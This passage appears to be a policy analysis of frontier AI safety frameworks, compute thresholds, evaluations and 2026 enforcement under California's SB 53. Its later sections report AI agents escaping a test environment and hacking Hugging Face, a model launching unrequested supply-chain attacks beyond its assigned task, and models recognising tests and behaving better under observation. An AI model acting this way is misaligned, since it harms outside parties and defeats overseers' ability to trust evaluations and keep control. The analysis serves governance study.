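Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ most for a model that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, can use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish what it finds. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to stop a state from stealing the model.

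A duty to delay remains in an appendix. It applies only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then waits until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
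- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic then waits until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are a few months apart, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither condition holds and the policy does not require a delay. This is the race that people feared in 2023. The policy also does not require a delay when Anthropic lacks good evidence about its competitors' unreleased models and safeguards, because both conditions depend on that evidence. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack this information and will have to use its judgement.

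In return, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on any internal models that pose significant extra risk. The report must assess the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. If Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Version 3.0 thus keeps the admission that METR wanted, but what was an exception is now the normal case.

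Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal in the roadmap is to develop a way of attacking the company's own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. The company describes the roadmap's goals as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will "strive to avoid" lowering them just because it can't meet them.

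Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The company's own officers and governing bodies decide whether a report meets these conditions. In February, Anthropic said none of its current models required such a review, though it was running trials. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

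### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason in version 3.0 was a collective action problem, the same worry about reckless rivals that motivated METR's exception. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also found the thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. It reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade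 other companies and governments to act, which had been one of the policy's original purposes.

Some of the safeguards Anthropic would need later may be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It also pointed to a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety.

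Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

Lost access cannot explain this change. Anthropic had helped develop the idea, had written the policy and needed only its own board's approval to revise it, after consulting the Trust. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with its 2023 post, led the work on version 3.0. Anthropic first softened its promise to pause in October 2024, when Biden was still president. The political climate was among Anthropic's reasons, so events in Washington may have contributed indirectly, but nobody outside the company took control of the policy from the people who wrote it.

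### An honest retreat

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but later viewed it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much its models added to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. They also point out that Anthropic has not lowered any existing safeguard, and that it now promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable.

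Their remaining worries are serious. A real pause would have shown that Anthropic believed the danger was real, and might have moved governments to act. A Risk Report that finds unacceptable risk and justifies the release anyway would not have that effect. Many people had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Other companies might now weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation.

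The case for honesty depends on the assumption that Anthropic would never have paused. Williams and Freund do think a pause was unlikely, but a promise can change what a company does before the company has to keep it. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it build stronger safeguards, because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard. It hopes the Roadmap will motivate its staff in the same way, although missing a goal doesn't require the company to stop anything. Williams and Freund suggest some firmer promises that would place little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

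### What changed in twelve revisions

Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length, which is unusual. To find out how much readers could learn about a typical revision from the company's own account, Zhu collected every public version he could find of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit. Seven had issued more than one labelled version, which gave him twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He traced each commitment across these pairs, for a total of 710 commitment instances.

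Zhu counted a change as material if it altered who must act, what the commitment covers, what triggers it, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. For example, he counted replacing "will" with "may" but not renumbering a section. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's changelog, announcement or other account would learn of the change and its direction.

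Companies gave such an account for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not identify 118 of these at all. For another 134 they named the commitment, or the type of commitment, without revealing what had happened to it. The silent revision rate therefore has a lenient and a strict form:

lenient: 118 / 392 ≈ 30 per cent

strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 ≈ 64 per cent

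The table gives the strict rate for each revision. The weakened share includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Material changes, including additions | Share weakened, excluding additions | Silent, strict measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 82% | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 93% | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 94% | 57% |
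| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 74% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 38% | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 46% | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 73% | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 65% | No account published |

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in some way. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70 per cent. He counted 173 new commitments separately. Treating them all as strengthenings would lower the share from 75 to about 48 per cent, but that would be too generous, because a new commitment may only describe what the company "may" do.

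Some of the unannounced changes were substantial. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and the changelog's twelve items did not include this change. Meta replaced its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number, and the new file no longer covered models that matched the frontier without exceeding it.

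By the strict measure, companies were silent about 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. So companies seem to have been vaguer about weakenings than strengthenings, but hardly more likely to leave them out altogether. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, but he thinks the pattern fits decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated rules and its actions.

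These figures are less certain because Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and language models did all the independent checks. Two further models coded a sample of fifty and agreed well with him on whether a change was material and on its direction. Their agreement on whether the company had announced the change was below the level that specialists in this method require even for tentative conclusions. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, but the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64, so the strict rate is safer to rely on. All the models were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. Anthropic's results don't look unusual compared with the others, but a few human coders would be a better check.

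### Before and after SB 53

SB 53, which requires companies to justify revisions to their frameworks, took effect on 1 January 2026. By the strict measure, the silent rate rose from 60 per cent for revisions completed before that date (92 of 153 changes) to 67 per cent for those completed after it (160 of 239). It should have fallen if the requirement had made companies more open.

This does not show that the law failed, let alone that it made companies more secretive. The comparison covers only three revisions before the date and five after. The same people usually write the whole account of a revision, so its 80 or so changes are much closer to one observation than to 80. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published revisions in both periods, and their figures moved in opposite directions, with Anthropic going from 56 to 67 per cent and Google DeepMind from 75 to 48.

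The comparison also leaves out four later revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Their silent rate is zero by definition, so including them would lower the later figure. The drop would probably be small, because the revision Zhu traced, from version 3.0 to 3.1, contained only five material changes. Four of those five weakened the framework. Anthropic had also published a redline for version 2.2, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

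The figures do support Zhu's narrower point about the duty, that a company can justify a revision in general terms without saying which commitments it changed. He proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. The AI Office already receives each update from the companies that have signed the European code, so it could work out each company's silent rate without any new law.

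### How much the frameworks promised

A company can avoid weakening its framework by promising very little from the start, so changes to a framework are more informative when we also know how strong it is. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for all 780 scores.

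Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18 each, xAI and Nvidia 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54, so most of these companies could have promised far more without inventing new practices.

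The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and the best practices together would earn 75 per cent. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, yet eight of the twelve companies scored zero for an executive risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit. The best practices for analysing risk would together earn only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for frontier models. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent.

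Stelling and colleagues scored documents against a deliberately demanding standard. They checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good or the company follows it. A company can therefore score well for detailed promises that it breaks, or badly because its framework is short, even if its staff are careful. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Their group, SaferAI, had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, so it counts commitments that version 3.0 removed.

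The two companies with the highest scores also had some of the highest shares of weakened commitments in Zhu's study. That may be partly because firm promises can be weakened more than vague ones.

### Adaptation or emptying

Some loosening is sensible. Companies wrote the first frameworks by guessing about models that did not exist, and a bad guess can waste effort or push staff to misjudge a risk. Stelling and colleagues observe that flexible frameworks may suit a company that is still learning how to manage risk. Companies wrote the frameworks for that purpose, but laws now use them to hold companies to their commitments. Flexibility makes this harder, because a regulator or a court needs commitments specific enough to check.

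Whether a company is right to loosen its safety framework depends first on its reason. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and began using it as a reason to run further tests. The company explained that it had chosen the trigger partly to have some threshold while it learned more, and that it no longer thought this ability, at the level set by the threshold, needed ASL-3 protection. The second reason is a claim about danger that other researchers can test.

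Anthropic dropped the pause for a different kind of reason. It concluded that it could not promise the stronger safeguards alone, not that future models would need less protection, and it still recommends those safeguards for the whole industry. If a careless competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause by Anthropic may do little good, and the change is reasonable. Anthropic has promised to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' when it relies on this argument in a Risk Report, so outsiders may later be able to judge whether the threat was real.

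It also matters whether a bad result still obliges the company to act. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which Zhu counts as a weakening. But Meta still promises to hold the model back unless its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. METR's 2023 design worked the same way, so the obligation survived. Google DeepMind said it had sharpened its definitions, but one seemingly smaller change will make it much harder for outsiders to show that a model has crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, while the new one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

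The timing of a revision is also evidence of its motive. A company has more to gain from loosening a threshold just after a model has crossed it than from doing so years before any model comes near it. xAI included specific thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025 and left them out of the final version in August. Between the two versions, it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues. The draft was not binding, and xAI may have had better reasons for removing the thresholds, but it published no account of the revision that could show them.

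Laws can encourage companies to loosen their frameworks. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. It said it made the change to align with "regulatory obligations". The European code's minimum is once every twelve months, so Microsoft seems to have relaxed its own stricter promise to match the law.

By these tests, version 3.0 is a mixed case. Anthropic's existing safeguards remain firm commitments, though Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet them. For more dangerous models, a missing safeguard now requires a pause only when Anthropic is well ahead or all its close competitors are safe. In a close race with a careless company, the policy keeps its name but no longer requires the pause that was its operative part. Anthropic at least announced this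 change and left the old versions on its website. An auditor in Illinois who starts work in 2028 with only the current text of a framework will not know what the company used to promise.

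## 2025 and 2026: whether thresholds and tests still pick out dangerous models

A compute threshold can stop working even if its text stays the same, whereas a company has to revise its safety framework to weaken it. The three state laws use a figure from 2023. Developers can now get more capable models from the same amount of computing, so that figure no longer marks the same level of danger. Tests can also become less useful, because once every new model passes a test, a regulator can't use the results to identify which model is the most dangerous.

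### Cheaper routes to the same ability

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. If efficiency improves *g* times a year, an ability that at first takes *C*₀ FLOP of training will take, after *t* years,

*C* = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

Suppose a dangerous ability needed 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023. The table shows what it would need three years later.

| Improvement per year | Compute needed in late 2026 | Time until the ability needs less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
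|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 15 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7 months |

The rates of 3 and 60 are the lowest and highest estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Even at the slowest rate, the developer would now be below both the American and the European thresholds. At that rate, and with the chip speed in Shavit's example, it would need about 1,400 H100 chips running at full speed for a month. At six times a year, it would need about 175, and the run would take only one and a half times as much computing as GPT-3 did.

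These estimates are too far apart to help a legislature that wants to lower its threshold on a schedule. Over three years, the difference between 3 and 60 times a year compounds to a factor of 8,000. The estimates also describe AI capability in general, and the compute needed for a particular ability, such as helping with a biological weapon, could fall faster or more slowly. *The Closing Window* points out that lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because dangerous training runs would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, governments probably couldn't regulate AI through compute.

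Part of the recent gain has come from training that follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, one form of this later training, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and becomes more likely to repeat approaches that succeeded. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most large language models used to get about a hundred times more pre-training than later training. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques that made the later stage far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million afterwards could get the same performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million and still spending $2 million afterwards.

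That is roughly 11 per cent of the original cost, though the estimate rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. If compute fell in proportion, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. The saving comes from using less compute for each gain in capability, not from a gap in the law. California counts the compute that a developer uses in later training.

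Developers and users can also spend computation after training has finished. A model can reason at greater length before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If it succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

A user who runs a model many times still has to recognise the attempt that worked. This is easy if the task is breaking into a computer, since it is clear whether the intruder got in, and much harder if the task is designing a pathogen. The computation used to run a model doesn't count towards a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses an earlier description of this computation as a loophole and considers whether governments could regulate it at the point of use instead. A rule triggered by unusually large amounts of it would become outdated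 in the same way as a training threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

### GPT-5 and the companies at the front

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known case of a better model that probably used less training compute. Epoch AI thinks its predecessor, GPT-4.5, very likely used more, but GPT-5 outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI could have applied the new training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments, data and time, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Instead, OpenAI did as much of the new training as it could on a smaller model.

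In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If both of Epoch's judgements are right, OpenAI's best model was well below the threshold that California wrote into law the following month. Epoch also reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so those models were below about 6.3 × 10²⁵. For most of that period, a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of the best models, although most of them were above the European threshold.

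The leading developers may still cross the compute thresholds, because they tend to use efficiency gains to build better models rather than the same models with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Going from GPT-4's level to the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations took nearly two years, until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, compared with about one year at Epoch's estimated rate. xAI's next model, Grok 4, used roughly five times the threshold.

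Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that growth in pre-training had paused but would resume. Companies were short of chips while they waited for new data centres, and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. One estimate it quotes is that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 graphics processors. OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work at the time.

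Improvements that take little compute will probably also run out. If post-training starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, one estimate of its recent pace, it will match pre-training after eight months. Tripling post-training compute from there would roughly double the total compute used for training. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5 had, though it said shortages of good data might prevent this.

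Thresholds are harder to apply to companies behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that the abilities of the most advanced models are likely to be widely available without restrictions within a year of appearing, including in models that people can download and run on a personal computer. A developer can also reach those abilities by distilling a larger model, and it isn't obvious whether the larger model's training compute should count towards the smaller one's total. Regulating only the first company to build a model that could help somebody make a weapon therefore doesn't do much to prevent that use.

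### How many models are above each threshold

Nobody outside the companies has an exact count. The table gives the available figures, including those CSIS derived from Epoch's data in May 2026. The two forecasts come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
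|---|---|---|
| Epoch's list, mid-2025 | 33, with 22 more that it could not rule out | 2 |
| CSIS, May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Forecasts made in 2025 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 | About 30 by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030 |

Published estimates put at least 33 models above the European threshold and three or four above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are fairly certain to exceed the American threshold. CSIS counted GPT-4.5 as the third, whereas Epoch AI puts that model below the threshold and Claude Opus 4 above it, on evidence it labels speculative. The true totals are probably higher, because Epoch's list includes no models from 2026. But Epoch's forecast that about ten models would pass 10²⁶ by the start of 2026 also looks high, since CSIS could identify only three in May. Epoch's forecast for the start of 2027 ranged from 10 models to 80.

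These numbers are uncertain because developers seldom publish the information outsiders need to calculate them. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the formula based on parameters and data, and the other multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Leaked figures for GPT-4 suggest that it was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At their maximum speed, those chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. Real training is slower, and Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations implies that the chips averaged about a third of their maximum speed.

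When neither method works, Epoch AI infers the compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Developers know their own figures and can still obey the law, but this error makes it hard for anyone else to notice when a developer hasn't disclosed a model that should be covered.

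### Whether Europe should raise or lower its figure

The EU can update its threshold more easily than the American states, which would need new legislation. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to change the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission adopts these acts under powers in an existing law, and they take effect unless the Parliament or the member states object.

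The Commission has had requests to use this power since at least July 2025. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. The Act already lets a developer claim an exception for its own model. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The Commission's text of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, gives the original threshold of 10²⁵.

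France and Germany want the threshold raised, while algorithmic efficiency is an argument for lowering it. The two sides are using the threshold for different purposes, and a single number can't serve both for long. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models of the day has to rise as training runs grow, or the Commission's staff will be supervising hundreds of models. But if the aim is to identify models that can do some particular harm, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve, because the harm is still just as serious. Anderljung and colleagues had considered both kinds of threshold in 2023.

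Epoch's list partly supports the French and German complaint. It includes Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, and three video generators that are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, these models would drop out, but so would GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probably GPT-5.

### A first filter, or the wrong thing to measure

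*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls thresholds fixed in law "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main reason is that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and keeps changing. GPT-5 and the range of the efficiency estimates are both good evidence for this.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who wrote *Training Compute Thresholds*, object that these critics treat a first filter as a measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate functions and argues that none can replace another.

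This defence still does not help with a dangerous model below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model, a power the American states lack, but its officials would first have to learn that the model was dangerous.

Caputo (2025) describes how compute also used to help regulators forecast what models would be able to do. While progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, regulators could roughly predict a model's capabilities from the size of the planned run and prepare for them. Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending, with serious consequences for rules that depend on such forecasts. Forecasting requires a fairly tight connection between compute and capability, even though a compute threshold can still work as a filter when the connection is loose.

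Another proposal is to apply frontier AI laws to large developers instead of to models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The state laws partly follow this approach by adding a revenue threshold, but they still apply only to developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

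A rule based on a company's size could have handled GPT-5 better than one based on training compute. OpenAI's final training run probably shrank, but its spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so a spending threshold would still have covered the company and its smaller model. It would not cover a small firm that reproduces a dangerous ability a year later, or a person who downloads a model and fine-tunes it, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training.

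On this evidence, the American threshold fails mainly by missing dangerous models. It missed most of the best models until at least late 2025, and it will keep missing capable models from companies behind the leaders, even if the largest companies' models stay above it. The European threshold catches nearly all the leading models but also some harmless ones, and over time it will miss more cheap models. Catching harmless models is the more tolerable mistake, because a developer can challenge a classification that is too strict.

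### What the tests can still measure

If compute cannot identify the dangerous models, more depends on the tests. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, puts the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more and states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. A time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so testers can measure it only if they have enough tasks that the model fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can give only a lower bound and cannot reliably tell which of two such models is ahead.

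Longer tasks would help for a while. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the British institute estimated that a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time, was doubling about every 4.2 months. If the ordinary time horizon grows as fast, it will rise from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, in 14 months. Test designers would have little more than a year to write tasks that take an expert a month and to time experts doing them.

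The quick biological tests that Anthropic's models mostly passed have the same weakness. A regulator can tell from such a result that the test is too easy for the model, but not that the model is dangerous.

Tests can still produce clear results when they measure an outcome directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by researchers from the British institute and Oxford University, reported that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs on a simulated network, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target gets from someone else. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets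 were outside the assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. The results leave little doubt that the newer model can carry out such an attack, but they don't predict how often either model would do so in ordinary use with its safeguards on.

A test that finds nothing dangerous is harder to interpret than one that does, especially when models can detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. During one OpenAI training run, the measured rate of such detection rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

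If testers could identify every trial in which the model recognised the test, discarding those trials would weaken the result only slightly. If they run 1,000 independent trials and see no harmful behaviour, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. Discarding the 206 trials in which the model recognised the test leaves 794 and raises the limit to 3/794, or 0.38 per cent. But testers can discard only the cases they detect, and a model may recognise a test without giving any sign of it. The limit then applies to all the trials in which they detected no recognition, and they don't know in how many of those the model took the situation to be real.

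The rise in test recognition within a single training run also makes comparisons between stages less reliable. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test a model at intervals during training. If harmful behaviour falls between an early test and a late one, the behaviour may have become rarer, or the model may have become better at recognising tests. The right decision about release would be opposite in the two cases.

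The main failure of dangerous-capability evaluations is that they produce results nobody can interpret. A test that shows a model doing something dangerous is still good evidence, and it would be enough to trigger a safeguard under a policy with a working "if-then" rule. But a test that finds nothing dangerous was always weak evidence, and it has become weaker for the most capable models. Rules that let a developer continue unless a test finds danger rely on this weak evidence.

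## February to December 2026: incidents and lawsuits test the rules

In February, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, became the first watchdog to accuse a company of breaking it. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The group claimed that OpenAI's own framework called for extra protection against such a model acting outside human control, and that the company had released it without that protection. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required the protection only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

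The Midas Project's complaint in September depended less on how one reads a sentence. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, the company said it would assess every new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these three releases contain none of the twelve tiers that OpenAI had said it would assign.

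OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. On this account, the newer document is more a guide for regulators than a new set of promises. But the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, as the Midas Project points out, so OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover the risk that worried people most that summer.

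The published reports don't show whether OpenAI skipped the assessments or did them and left them out. If it skipped them, it may have failed to follow its own framework, and if it left them out, it may have failed to publish the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires. The maximum fines for all twelve missing tiers would total less than three hours' revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion a year.

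The complaint also shows that outside groups do some of the checking. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by comparing public documents, which is roughly what METR hoped outsiders would do when it designed scaling policies. This method only works when there is public evidence of a broken promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said of the developers, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," so this kind of checking also gives a company a reason to promise less next time.

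### Why the break-in at Hugging Face did not count

In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident".

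| Kind of incident | What else the definition requires | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | The target was another company's system, and nobody reported an injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Nobody reported harm near this scale |
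| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

California's legislators had foreseen this type of attack. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The break-in fell outside the first three kinds because it did too little damage. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the attack had exposed Hugging Face's customer or partner data, but data theft does not count as bodily injury, and the data would have to be extremely valuable for the damage to reach a billion dollars.

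The fourth kind is the closest fit, since it doesn't require an injury. The exemption for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. A prosecutor would still have to show that the agents deceived the company, rather than just getting out while nobody was looking, and that they did so in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Reasonable officials could disagree about the last part. An attack by several hundred agents acting together does look like evidence of greater danger, but the statute sets no threshold for "materially".

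The law may have another gap, because all four definitions apply only to models above its compute threshold. OpenAI said the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. Outsiders can't check whether either model crossed the threshold. If neither did, the same attack could have killed someone without counting as a critical safety incident.

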